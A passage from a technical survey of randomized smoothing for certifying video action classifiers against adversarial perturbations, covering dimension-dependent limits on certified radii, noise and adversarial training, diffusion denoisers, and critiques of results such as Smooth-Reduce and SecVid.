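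σ/(2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

The exponent of d in the denominator is 0 at p = 2, 1/4 at p = 4 and 1/2 for ℓ∞. For every p above 2, the bound falls as the input dimension grows, if σ and the vote shares stay the same.

The proof uses a simple base classifier that adds up all the values of the noisy input and returns A if the total is below a threshold. Brightening every value by ε raises the total by dε. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent noise values partly cancel. Brightening each value by a few times σ/√d is therefore enough to push the total across the threshold. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, turns this into the formula above. The shape of the noise hardly matters because a sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian whatever distribution each term has.

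Gaussian noise already comes close to the limit. With two classes and p_A = 0.9, its ℓ∞ certificate is 1.28σ/√d, and the limit is 2.24σ/√d. For a 16-frame clip at σ = 0.5, Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 0.21 grey levels, and no other independent noise with the same σ and p_A could certify more than 0.37.

The first bound becomes loose as p_A approaches 1, but Kumar and colleagues proved a second bound for generalised Gaussian noise. This family includes Gaussian and Laplace noise and approaches uniform noise at one extreme. At p_A = 0.999, the second bound limits the certificate to 3.4 times the Gaussian one.

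These bounds leave open one possibility, that the network might classify images more easily under some noise shapes, which would raise p_A at the same σ. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a new network for each noise shape and noise level. For the image with the median certificate, p_A depended on σ but hardly at all on the noise shape.

A poor choice of noise can also make the certified radius much smaller. For uniform noise on a cube, Kumar and colleagues proved that the ℓp radius is below 2√3σ/d^(1 − 1/p), even if the vote is unanimous. This bound falls as 1/d for ℓ∞ and as 1/√d for ℓ2, because a high-dimensional cube barely overlaps a slightly shifted copy of itself. At σ = 0.5, if every value of a 16-frame clip shifts by one grey level, the original and shifted cubes share only about e^(−1365) of their volume, so a base classifier could tell the two noise distributions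 apart almost without error. For this clip, the bound keeps the ℓ∞ radius below a thousandth of a grey level.

Kumar and colleagues also note that the Gaussian ℓ∞ radius stops shrinking if σ can grow in proportion to √d without lowering p_A, as in the static scene of the previous section. On resized CIFAR-10 images, p_A rose enough with resolution to increase the radii for ℓp norms with p > 2, even with σ fixed at 0.12. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, however, these radii fell almost as fast as the formula predicts for a constant p_A.

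### Noise that need not be independent

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues does not cover noise that is correlated across neighbouring pixels or frames. Blum and colleagues removed the assumption of independence. They asked how much noise a certificate needs to hold for every base classifier whose top class leads the runner-up by more than a margin δ. Here δ is a difference between probabilities, not a perturbation.

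The proof compares the noise with a shifted copy of itself. If an allowed shift changes the probability of some event by more than δ, one can build a base classifier on which the certificate fails, so the noise distribution must stay almost the same after every allowed shift. In one dimension, the noise must therefore spread over a range comparable to the size of the shift.

An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows shifts that move every value up or down by ε. Each such shift has an ℓ2 length of about ε√d, and at least d/2 of them can be chosen to be mutually perpendicular. The noise must have a spread of order ε√d along each of these directions, so by Pythagoras' theorem its total squared length is of order ε²d², or ε²d per value. Blum and colleagues then set aside the value with the most noise and repeat the argument on the rest, which shows that nearly all values need this much noise.

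The result for general p is that at least 99% of the values need a noise variance of order

ε² d^(1 − 2/p) (1 − δ)/δ².

For ℓ∞, the standard deviation of the noise has to grow in proportion to √d. Gaussian noise needs the same growth, so Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost optimal. Their description of any independent noise that meets the requirement as heavy-tailed, or prone to extreme values, is misleading, because they show in their appendix that ordinary Gaussian noise meets it if σ is large enough.

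"Almost optimal" refers to the growth with d, and the constants leave a wide gap between the proved minimum and the noise that Gaussian smoothing needs. For a 16-frame clip, a target of 8 grey levels and a vote of 90% to 10%, Gaussian noise needs σ = 19. Kumar and colleagues' bound shows that any independent noise needs at least 10.9. Blum and colleagues' theorem for arbitrary noise requires a root-mean-square value of only 0.48, about a fortieth of the Gaussian figure. They did not try to optimise their constants, so the true minimum for correlated noise could be anywhere between 0.48 and 19.

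Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved the most general of the three limits. Their theorem even allows the noise distribution to differ from one input to the next. It rests on a definition of useful smoothing with two conditions:

1. If a base classifier gives a class a probability of at least 1/2 + s at one input, that class keeps at least half the vote at every input within distance ε.
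2. For any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier gives clearly different probabilities under their noise.

The second condition excludes noise so strong that all inputs look alike. Without it, a certificate could have any radius, but the smoothed classifier would be nearly constant. Yang and colleagues proved that, for small s, ε cannot exceed a constant for ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and ℓ2, or a constant times d^(−1/2 + 1/p) when p is above 2. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible scaling with d for every p from 1 to ∞.

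The proof treats smoothing as a map from each input to a probability distribution over its noisy copies. To be useful, the map must keep nearby inputs close together and distant inputs apart, so it must roughly preserve distances. But changing d values of an input by 1 each moves it a distance of only 1 in ℓ∞ space, compared with √d in ℓ2 space. Distances between probability distributions behave like ℓ2 distances in this respect, so a map from ℓ∞ space to these distributions must distort distances by a factor of about √d.

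For ℓ∞, the second condition, which Yang and colleagues call very mild, is stricter than a video classifier needs. Two clips that differ only in one pixel value, black in one and white in the other, are a distance of 1 apart in ℓ∞, so the condition requires smoothing to keep them distinguishable. A classifier of human actions does not need to tell them apart. The theorem therefore does not rule out smoothing that blurs single pixels beyond recognition but preserves the scene.

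The ℓ2 limit likewise depends on how far apart the inputs are. If two static scenes differ by an ℓ2 distance D in each frame, their T-frame clips differ by D√T. The distance between the inputs that the classifier has to separate therefore grows with clip length, so a certified radius that grows as √T is consistent with the theorem.

The same paper compares many noise shapes in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to its theory for inputs with a close vote, the noise should be shaped like a cube for ℓ1, a sphere for ℓ2, and a complicated polytope that a sphere approximates well for ℓ∞. The experimental results were consistent with the theory. Spherical noise gave better ℓ∞ certificates than cubical noise, and no other spherical distribution tested beat the Gaussian for ℓ2.

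The only clear gain over Gaussian noise was for ℓ1, where uniform noise did better. At p_A = 0.6, uniform noise certifies an ℓ1 radius of 0.35σ and Gaussian noise 0.25σ. At p_A = 0.99, Gaussian noise certifies the larger radius, 2.33σ compared with 1.70σ for uniform noise. Uniform noise still gave significantly higher certified accuracy on both datasets when each method used its best noise level for each radius.

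### Whether ℓ2 radii shrink as well

The limits so far leave the Gaussian ℓ2 radius intact, but some later papers describe it as shrinking too. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, write that its upper bound falls in proportion to 1/√d, and they use this to motivate splitting an image into two smaller ones. They rely on a 2021 theorem by Wu and colleagues. As they quote it, for continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin, the certified ℓ2 radius r satisfies

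r < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹(p_A/(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)).

Ψ(t) is the probability that the noise has ℓ2 norm below t, so a fraction p of the noisy copies lie within ℓ2 distance Ψ⁻¹(p) of the input.

The factor 5/√d does fall with d, but for Gaussian noise Ψ⁻¹ grows at almost the same rate. The length of high-dimensional Gaussian noise hardly varies. For a 16-frame clip at σ = 0.25 it is 194.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.18. The distance that contains half of the noisy copies is therefore about 194.0, and the distance that contains 99.9% of them is about 194.5. Both are close to σ√d. Substituting this into the theorem gives

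r < (5/√d) × σ√d = 5σ,

and the dimension cancels.

The bound falls as 1/√d only if σ falls too. Xia and colleagues illustrate the decline with a graph in which σ equals 1/√d, which keeps the length of the noise vector at about 1 for every input size. The table compares this choice with a fixed σ, both at p_A = 0.999.

| Input | Bound on r at σ = 0.25 | σ = 1/√d, in grey levels | Bound on r at σ = 1/√d |
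|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 1.30 | 4.6 | 0.094 |
| ImageNet-size image | 1.26 | 0.66 | 0.013 |
| Clip of 16 frames | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.0065 |
| Sub-video of 64 frames | 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.0032 |

With σ = 1/√d, the noise on a 16-frame clip would be a third of a grey level, hundreds of times weaker than the noise people use for smoothing, so a tiny certified radius is to be expected. At σ = 0.25, the actual Gaussian certificate for p_A = 0.999 is 0.77 in all four rows.

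The bound also has no practical effect for Gaussian noise, because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ with 100,000 samples. A radius of 5σ would require a p_A of about 0.9999997, which takes about 24 million unanimous votes to establish at α = 0.001.

With Gaussian noise, a video's certified ℓ2 radius is smaller than an image's only if the video network needs a smaller σ or gets a lower p_A. With some other noise distributions, such as the uniform noise on a cube described above, the ℓ2 radius shrinks as the dimension grows, even at fixed σ.

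The same check is useful for other formulas, because papers often measure noise by a scale parameter that is not the standard deviation per value, σ. Yang and colleagues give two certificates for noise whose density falls exponentially with its largest component, at a scale λ. The ℓ1 radius is 2dλ(p_A − 1/2), and the ℓ∞ radius is λ ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))). For this noise, λ is about √3σ/d. At fixed σ, the ℓ1 radius is therefore constant, even though its formula contains d, and the ℓ∞ radius falls as 1/d, even though its formula does not.

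Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ1 ball of radius b. Every certified ℓp radius is below 2b/d, which they describe as a worse dependence on d than that of independent noise. Each coordinate of this noise has a standard deviation σ of about √2·b/d, so the bound is about 1.4σ for inputs of any size.

### Certificates that use more than the vote share

All of these limits concern certificates that hold for any base classifier with the same vote. Kumar and colleagues state that their results apply to certificates computed from p_A and p_B alone, and that using more information could in theory give larger certificates. Yang and colleagues also suggest using more information, as well as making better use of the many classes in a real task. Their theorem assumes two classes, but it also applies to current certificates because these compare only the top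 two classes.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also counts the base classifier's votes under a second noise distribution. The worst-case classifier must then match two measured probabilities instead of one, which rules out some of the classifiers that made the original certificate small. The method uses the extra votes only to compute the certificate, so the smoothed classifier's predictions stay the same.

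The second noise distribution is informative only if it covers much the same region as the first, so it has to be chosen with care when d is large. Noisy copies of a 16-frame clip lie about 194.0 from the original at σ = 0.25 and about 201.7 at σ = 0.26. These distances have standard deviations below 0.2, so the two sets of points practically never overlap. A worst-case classifier could therefore match any vote at σ = 0.26 and still have the harmful flat boundary where the copies at σ = 0.25 fall.

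*[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023), a reproducibility study, set out to check two claims from the original paper. The first is that, under mild assumptions, the method certifies an ℓ2 radius that grows at least in proportion to √d, which by the conversion above would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant. The second is that its certificates are consistently larger than the standard ones on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values and MNIST images have 784, so the claimed improvements are for inputs hundreds of times smaller than a video clip.

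The √d claim assumes that the classifier's correct answers are concentrated around the input. As an idealised example, suppose that f returned the right class at every point within 196 of the clip, about 1% beyond the typical noise length of 194. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to any fixed perturbation, so noise of length 194 plus a perturbation of length L ends up about √(194² + L²) from the clip. This distance stays within 196 until L reaches about 28. The smoothed classifier would therefore have a radius of about 28, equivalent to about 9 grey levels on every value, whereas the standard certificate gives at most 0.95. If the margin stays at 1% as d grows, the radius grows as √d.

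No real network is likely to satisfy the assumption in this form, because f itself would then have no adversarial examples within 196 of the clip. Votes can show only that f is right at nearly all of the sampled points, and the few exceptions might lie where an attacker would move the noise. How much of the √d growth holds for video depends on how close a trained video network comes to satisfying the assumption and how many samples it takes to confirm this.

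In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) make the general argument that the limits come from how people compute certificates, not from smoothing. They compare the usual certificate with a perfect one, which would use full knowledge of f to find the lowest vote share any perturbation of a given length can cause. The usual certificate ignores how the decision boundary curves, so if the wrong class occupies only a thin cone, the smoothed classifier can be very stable while its certificate is poor.

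The proof covers noise spread evenly over a ball of radius r. For the thinnest cone, the gap between the two guaranteed vote shares approaches 1 as d grows, so the usual certificate guarantees nothing on a trivially easy task. This result again assumes that the total noise stays fixed. If r instead grows as σ√d, so that each value keeps the same noise, a perturbation of length 2σ leaves a guaranteed share of about 32% when the true share is close to 100%, and this gap stays about the same for all large d.

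Ettedgui and colleagues also looked for underestimates in trained networks. For ball-shaped noise, they proved that the usual certificate cannot be perfect at an input where a slightly larger ball gives the correct class a larger share of the vote. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks and found this increase for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The test shows that better certificates exist for these images but does not measure how much larger they would be.

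In principle, using enough different noise distributions can bring the certificate arbitrarily close to the perfect one. The proof divides the space around the input into small cubes and samples the classifier in each. The number of cubes grows exponentially with d. Cutting every axis of a 16-frame clip once gives 2^602,112 cubes. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the work. For example, if the boundary is known to be a cone centred on the input, two noise distributions determine its angle and give the perfect certificate.

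Ettedgui and colleagues also show that when the extra measurements use Gaussian noise, some of the calculations need random samples in only two dimensions, whatever the size of the input. The remaining obstacle is finding the worst classifier that matches all the measured votes. They describe this as a hard optimisation problem and do not solve it.

Other ways of gathering information also take a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which used many statistics of the classifier's output, was about 100 times slower than certificates based on the vote alone. Ettedgui and colleagues mention methods that use the derivatives of the smoothed classifier, but even the first derivatives are extremely demanding to compute. But some facts about a video network require no extra computation. If the network's design guarantees that it ignores certain frames, as in the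 two-frame example of the previous section, the certificate can exclude those frames from the length of an attack.

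## Keeping a video classifier accurate under noise

The certified radius depends on σ, which the user chooses, and on p_A, which reflects how well the base classifier recognises noisy clips. Doubling σ doubles the radius only if p_A does not change. If doubling σ lowers p_A from 0.99 to below about 0.88, the radius shrinks.

### What noise does to ordinary video networks

*A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of video networks under noise, blur, compression and other common faults at five levels of severity. The networks in the table had no special training against noise. Four are convolutional, and TimeSformer and MViT are transformers, which relate distant patches of a clip to each other directly. Kinetics-400 is a large collection of videos of human actions in 400 classes, and SSv2 (Something-Something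 v2) contains videos of people handling everyday objects. Each figure is accuracy under Gaussian noise as a percentage of accuracy on clean videos, averaged over the five levels.

| Network | Kinetics-400 | UCF-101 | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 47 | 41 | – |
| I3D | 46 | 50 | 42 |
| SlowFast | 36 | 38 | 12 |
| X3D | 49 | 18 | 57 |
| TimeSformer | 75 | 61 | 46 |
| MViT | 87 | 79 | – |

The transformers kept more of their accuracy on Kinetics-400 and UCF-101. Size does not explain this, since MViT (37 million parameters) is only slightly larger than R3D (33 million). X3D, the smallest network, did best on SSv2.

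These results limit what smoothing could certify. Accuracy on one noisy copy of each video estimates the average probability that the base classifier returns the right class. The right class can win more than half the votes on at most twice that percentage of videos. SlowFast's accuracy on noisy SSv2 videos works out at about 7.5%, so the short formula could certify the right class for at most 15% of them. R3D's accuracy on noisy Kinetics-400 videos is about 35%, which gives a limit of about 70%. Both limits are averages over the severity levels, which the paper does not express as values of σ.

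Schiappa and colleagues found that networks tested on SSv2 often assigned noisy videos to a handful of classes. SlowFast, for example, favoured "Showing something next to something" under several kinds of pixel noise. A smoothed classifier with low accuracy under noise could therefore certify wrong answers with large radii, not only abstain or certify small radii.

One reason for the failures is that ordinary networks rely on fine detail, where most of the noise is. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) filtered Gaussian noise to keep either its rapid or its slow variations and added the result to videos. An ordinarily trained network tolerated the rapid variations less well than networks trained against attacks or on videos with shifted fine detail. Independent noise is equally strong at all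 frequencies, so a filter that keeps only the lower half of the frequencies along height, width and time removes seven eighths of the noise power, which reduces σ = 0.5 to about 0.18. A network can learn to do something similar, but it then loses small objects and fast movements too.

### Training on noisy clips

Noise training adds fresh noise at the chosen σ to every training clip and keeps the clip's original label. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) explains why this increases the certified radius. The radius grows with the probability that f returns the right class under noise. Training can't maximize this probability directly because a count of right and wrong answers provides no gradient, so it raises the network's average score for the right class, which changes smoothly with the weights.

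This procedure is not specific to images. For video, each training step adds independent noise to all frames and runs the network once, so it takes about as much compute as an ordinary step. Training is more likely to be difficult at the start, because a network with weights from clean video may get nearly everything wrong at σ = 0.5. A common-sense solution is to begin with weak noise and raise σ in stages. The last stage should use the σ of the certificate, because the certificate depends on p_A at that noise level.

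Schiappa and colleagues tried a related form of training on UCF-101, using mild speckle noise, Gaussian noise and rotation, then tested the networks on stronger corruptions of other types. The convolutional ResNet50 benefited, but the transformer MViT gained little. This is weak evidence against noise training for transformers, because smoothing uses the same noise in training and in use, which is easier to handle than unfamiliar corruptions.

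Noise that is independent from frame to frame can be averaged away in a static scene, but it also looks like motion. In a clean video from a fixed camera, the difference between two consecutive frames is zero wherever nothing moves. With noise of σ = 0.25 on each frame, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.35 at every pixel. If an edge with a contrast of 0.2 moves by one pixel, the change is smaller than the noise at any single pixel, but averaged along an edge 50 pixels long it is four standard deviations above zero. Along an edge of five pixels it is only 1.3 standard deviations above zero, so the movement of a hand may still be detectable at noise levels that hide the movement of a finger.

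The effect of losing motion cues depends on the dataset. When Schiappa and colleagues reversed the frames, networks kept at least 92% of their accuracy on Kinetics-400 but only 22% to 46% on SSv2, where many actions become different ones when played backwards. Networks for Kinetics-400 can lose most motion cues and still recognize the action from its setting and objects. A good result under noise on Kinetics-400 or UCF-101 is therefore weak evidence of how well a network will do on tasks that depend on the direction of movement.

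### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Noise training teaches f to handle random changes, but an attacker chooses a change that shifts the whole vote. Salman and colleagues developed SmoothAdv in 2019 to address this. For each training input, the method searches for a small perturbation that lowers the right class's average score over several noisy copies, then trains f on noisy copies of the perturbed input. The attack has to target the average because a perturbation that makes f misclassify one noisy copy may have no effect on the others.

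In ImageNet results that Carlini and colleagues collected, SmoothAdv certified 56% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 20% at 3.0, while noise training certified 49% and 12%. SmoothAdv's smoothed classifiers were slightly less accurate on clean images, at 65% and 40% for the models used at those two radii, compared with 67% and 44% for noise training.

The improvement slows training because every step of the search runs the network on several noisy copies of the input. With ten steps and four copies, for example, one training input needs 40 passes before the network's weights are updated. Vaishnavi and colleagues found that SmoothAdv took 46 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10. MACER, which directly maximises an approximation of the radius, took 21 times as long, and SmoothMix, which trains on mixtures of inputs and their attacked versions, took 5 times as long. A 3D network is already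 slow to train, so a factor of 46 could make SmoothAdv impractical for many video researchers.

Vaishnavi and colleagues shorten training by transferring robustness from one network to another. A trained teacher and a new student receive the same noisy images, and the student learns to match the teacher's scores. On CIFAR-10, this was eight times faster than SmoothMix on average. With one of the newer architectures at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 59.4%, compared with 56.4% when the same architecture was trained from scratch with SmoothMix. The method also worked on ImageNet. If no teacher exists, they suggest training a simpler network first, which would suit video because small 3D networks take much less compute to train than large ones.

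The evidence from video comes from adversarial training without smoothing. Wang and colleagues trained a small 3D network on attacks that change each value by up to 8 grey levels. On UCF-101, standard adversarial training took 102 minutes and lowered clean accuracy from 51.1% to 42.5%. On HMDB-51, a collection of about 7,000 videos in 51 action classes, clean accuracy fell from 37.9% to 15.7%. A faster version, which uses a single attack step and varies the fine detail of the training videos, took 24 minutes on UCF-101. Its clean accuracy was 45.3% on UCF-101 and 35.2% on HMDB-51.

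The faster version also resisted attacks better. Under a strong attack of 10 grey levels, it reached 34.3% accuracy on UCF-101, compared with 30.4% for the standard version. A single-step attack might also make SmoothAdv fast enough for video. But Wang and colleagues attacked the plain network and did not measure votes under noise, so their results don't show whether p_A would rise.

### A denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier

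A different approach puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier f. A bad denoiser lowers p_A, but the certificate remains valid.

How well this works has depended on the quality of the denoiser. In 2020, Salman and colleagues trained denoisers for this purpose and certified 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, fewer than were certified with noise training a year earlier. A first attempt with a diffusion model in 2021 reached 41%. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reached the 71.1% reported earlier by using a better diffusion model and a stronger classifier, neither of which they trained further.

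Diffusion models suit this role because they learn to remove Gaussian noise of many known strengths. At step t of the noise schedule, a training image x becomes

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z,

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The factor α_t, which has nothing to do with the failure probability α, falls towards 0 as the noise takes over. Smoothing adds noise without fading the image. Dividing the formula by √α_t restores the image to full strength and leaves noise with a standard deviation of √((1 − α_t)/α_t), so the right step for a given noise level is the one where

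σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

The diffusion models that Carlini and colleagues used take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1. Noise of σ = 0.25 on the usual scale is therefore 0.5 on the model's scale, which corresponds to α_t = 0.8. Similarly, σ = 0.5 corresponds to α_t = 0.5, and σ = 1.0 to α_t = 0.2. Before denoising, the procedure multiplies the noisy image by √α_t so it looks like the diffusion model's training data at step t.

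A radius computed on the model's scale must be halved to apply to pixel values from 0 to 1. The same diffusion model works at any σ, whereas noise training usually needs a new network for each σ.

Image generators normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate after a single step. They argue that the noisy image already contains all the available information. Each further step adds some new noise and makes the denoiser fill in missing parts, which is partly the classifier's job. *DensePure* reduces this problem by taking a vote over repeated runs, so arbitrary details in any one run matter less.

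The classifier may still need to adapt to denoised images. On CIFAR-10, further training on them raised certified accuracy from 63.0% to 65.5% at a radius of 0.5, and from 32.1% to 35.5% at a radius of 1.0, where the best SmoothAdv model reached 39.6%. Strong noise destroys information that no denoiser can recover, and a network trained on noisy images from the start seems to use the remaining information better.

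Carlini and colleagues certified only images, but the matching formula also applies to a video diffusion model if its training adds independent noise of equal strength to every pixel of every frame. Many video generators instead add noise to a compressed version of the video. The formula does not apply to them, because Gaussian noise on the pixels is no longer Gaussian with a known strength after an encoder compresses the video.

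### Denoising frames separately or together

The simplest video version runs an image denoiser on each frame. This needs no video diffusion model, but it gives up the main advantage of a longer input, which is that noise can be averaged across frames. In a static region with σ = 0.5, a denoiser that uses 16 frames together can reduce the noise to σ = 0.125. A single-frame denoiser works at the full noise level, and if it removes a faint detail from all 16 frames, the classifier cannot recover it.

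Denoising each frame separately can also create false motion. If the full diffusion process generates slightly different textures for each frame, surfaces appear to flicker. A single denoising step should cause less flicker because its output is close to an average of the plausible clean images, which is blurred but steadier. A joint denoiser avoids the problem in static regions, but it has to align noisy frames where objects move, and alignment errors leave ghost images. The denoiser must also use only the noisy frames. If it took motion information from the original video file, an attacker could alter that information directly and the certificate would no longer hold.

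*Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (Song, Cong and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on both approaches, though without certificates. Song and colleagues tested two widely used 3D networks, C3D and I3D, on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. One defence they applied, frame by frame, was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. DiffPure lowered accuracy on clean videos by 5 to 8 points, for example from 78.3% to 71.5% for C3D on UCF-101. Classifying a video after DiffPure is much like casting one vote in denoised smoothing, so an image denoiser can leave most actions recognisable. Song and colleagues do not report the noise level, so the result cannot be converted into a p_A at a particular σ.

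The SecVid defence compresses each frame into a coarse code and rebuilds it. During training, a penalty discourages differences between consecutive rebuilt frames after correcting for motion. The penalty raised accuracy on attacked videos by a relative 3.3% to 9.1%, which suggests that consistency over time helps. The 9.1% gain depends on a score listed as 100% in that comparison but as 83.0% in the main results, and with the lower score it falls to about 5%.

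Denoising every frame is slow. On UCF-101, DiffPure increased C3D's running time from 6 to 458 milliseconds per video, and across all settings it was 43 to 74 times slower than the unprotected network. At 458 milliseconds per vote, 10,000 votes would take 76 minutes for one video, compared with about a minute without the denoiser. A single denoising step would be faster than DiffPure's repeated steps, but 10,000 votes on a 16-frame clip would still need 160,000 denoiser calls. The ImageNet denoiser that Carlini and colleagues used has 552 million parameters, while the video networks in the first table have between 4 and 122 million, so denoising would probably take most of the computing time. In 2025, Lei and colleagues built a single network that denoises and classifies images together. A video version, if someone can train one, would save more computation than the image version does.

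### Smoothing as a baseline against video attacks

Song and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing, using the code that Cohen and colleagues released. They collected 3,911 attacked videos from five types of attack. They kept only videos that the unprotected network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so that network's accuracy on this set is 0%. The ranges below cover the five attack types.

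| Accuracy (%) | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, HMDB-51 | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean videos, no defence | 78.3 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 62.5 |
| Clean videos, smoothing | 65.6 | 51.2 | 53.8 | 54.3 |
| Clean videos, SecVid | 73.7 | 56.9 | 85.2 | 60.3 |
| Attacked videos, smoothing | 11–23 | 6–32 | 9–25 | 6–29 |
| Attacked videos, SecVid | 79–100 | 82–100 | 83–97 | 83–94 |

Smoothing did badly in this comparison, but this is consistent with the theorem because the attacks were far too large for any certificate to cover. Most of them could change every value by up to 8 grey levels. On a 16-frame clip of 112 × 112 pixels, the largest such change has an ℓ2 length about 25 times the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.25. The two StyleFool attacks change colours and textures without a fixed limit.

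It is also unclear how fully Song and colleagues implemented smoothing. They don't report σ or the number of noisy copies, and they treat smoothing as taking the same time to run as the unprotected network. Classifying 100 noisy copies one after another would take about 100 times as long, so they may have used very few copies or left the vote out of the timing. Some of the attacked sets were also small, and the lowest score for C3D corresponds to two correct answers out of 32 videos.

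I3D's clean accuracy fell by 34 points on UCF-101, which is consistent with the collapse under noise that Joshi and colleagues saw when they certified UCF-101 classifiers. On HMDB-51 it fell by only 8 points. The cause of the difference is hard to identify without the noise level and the training details.

SecVid's high scores are not certificates either. For a given classifier and perturbation limit, the share of inputs that no attacker can break is at least the certified accuracy, which counts only inputs with a proof, and at most the accuracy under attack, since a stronger attack may break more inputs. Song and colleagues generated the five main attacks against the unprotected networks. When they attacked SecVid itself with patches of random noise in the videos, accuracy fell to between 72% and 89%. They expect SecVid to withstand attackers who know the network's weights, but they did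 not test this because code for some of those attacks was not public.

A newer benchmark, *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much such scores can depend on the attack. It tests 30 video networks, 14 attacks and 10 defences on 100 videos from Kinetics-400. The table gives accuracy under three of the attacks, averaged over the networks. I-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, and the other two columns are named after the attacks' inventors.

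| Accuracy under attack (%) | I-FGSM | Korhonen | Zhang (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.2 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| Rotating the video | 14.0 | 58.0 | 8.0 |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2 | 56.0 | 6.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2 | 34.7 | 4.4 |
| Median over neighbouring frames | 3.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 |

The other two columns show that rotation is not a strong defence, although testing only the Korhonen attack would suggest that it is. Plinskiy and colleagues also warn that attacks prepared without the defence in place can make it look stronger than it is.

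The median filter slightly lowered accuracy under all seven attacks in the comparison. This is not evidence against denoising over time within a smoothed classifier, because smoothing noise is independent from frame to frame, while an attacker's changes may not be. The benchmark's software includes randomized smoothing and VideoPure, a diffusion-based defence for video, but the published defence results cover neither.

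## Certifying whole videos from clips and sub-videos

The main published attempt to certify a video classifier by smoothing is the UCF-101 experiment in *Smooth-Reduce*. Joshi and colleagues smoothed an ordinary video network, found low certified accuracy, and tried to raise it by combining the network's scores on many overlapping stretches of each video. They report larger radii, but their algorithm adds separate noise to each stretch, so the radius it computes is too large for the original video.

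### The network and the baseline

Joshi and colleagues took a 3D ResNeXt-101 pretrained on the Kinetics videos and retrained it on UCF-101, using clips of 8 or 16 consecutive frames. They added Gaussian noise to the training clips and raised it from zero to the target level in steps of 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They report that the base model is about 86% accurate on clean test videos.

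Standard smoothing treats the network's whole routine as the base classifier f, so each noisy copy of the video gives one vote. The experiment used noise levels σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with n₀ = 10 noisy copies to guess the class and n = 1,000 to count votes. The paper gives the failure probability as α = 0.001%, or one in 100,000, but the percent sign may be a typo, since the image experiments used 0.001. Even if all 1,000 copies vote for the same class, the certified radius is at most about 2.3σ with α = 0.001%, or 2.5σ with α = 0.001.

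Ten copies are also too few to guess the class reliably. If the right class has 60% of the vote and a single rival has the rest, the rival wins in about a quarter of such small samples, with ties broken at random. CERTIFY then counts votes for the wrong class and abstains, although counting the right class's share of 1,000 votes would have been enough to certify a small radius.

### Combining overlapping sub-videos

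Smooth-Reduce keeps the trained network and changes what happens before each vote:

1. Take k overlapping sub-videos of 64 or 128 frames from the video.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise to each sub-video.
3. Run the network's usual routine on each noisy sub-video, averaging the scores of its clips.
4. Combine the scores of the k sub-videos class by class, using either the maximum (Smooth-Max) or the mean (Smooth-Mean), and give one vote to the class with the highest result.
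5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are n votes, and compute the radius from them as in CERTIFY.

Joshi and colleagues first tried single clips instead of sub-videos, but accuracy dropped sharply. A 64-frame sub-video contains four clips of 16 frames or eight clips of 8 frames, so each sub-video's score is already based on several clips. They do not state how many sub-videos they took from each video or how far apart the sub-videos started.

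The idea comes from ensembles, in which several networks classify the same input and their averaged scores vary less than those of any one network. Training several noise-resistant networks takes a lot of compute, so Smooth-Reduce instead gives one network several views of the input. For still images, the views are crops of a slightly enlarged picture. Joshi and colleagues call these crops patches.

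### What the video curves show

The video results appear only as curves of certified accuracy against radius. The labels on the accuracy axes stop at 80% for σ = 0.25 and at 40% for σ = 0.5. For σ = 1.0, they stop at 15% in the plot comparing clip lengths and at 8% in the plot comparing sub-video lengths. These are rough ceilings, but they imply that no method certified much more than 15% of the videos at σ = 1.0, even at radius 0. At the same σ, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 44% of images, although it had ten times as many classes to choose from.

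According to Joshi and colleagues, both versions of Smooth-Reduce did better than standard smoothing, and Smooth-Mean did best. Clips of 16 frames gave higher certified accuracy than clips of 8. The plot whose axis stops at 8% contains only networks with 8-frame clips, which supports this. Sub-videos of 128 frames did better than those of 64, mainly with Smooth-Mean.

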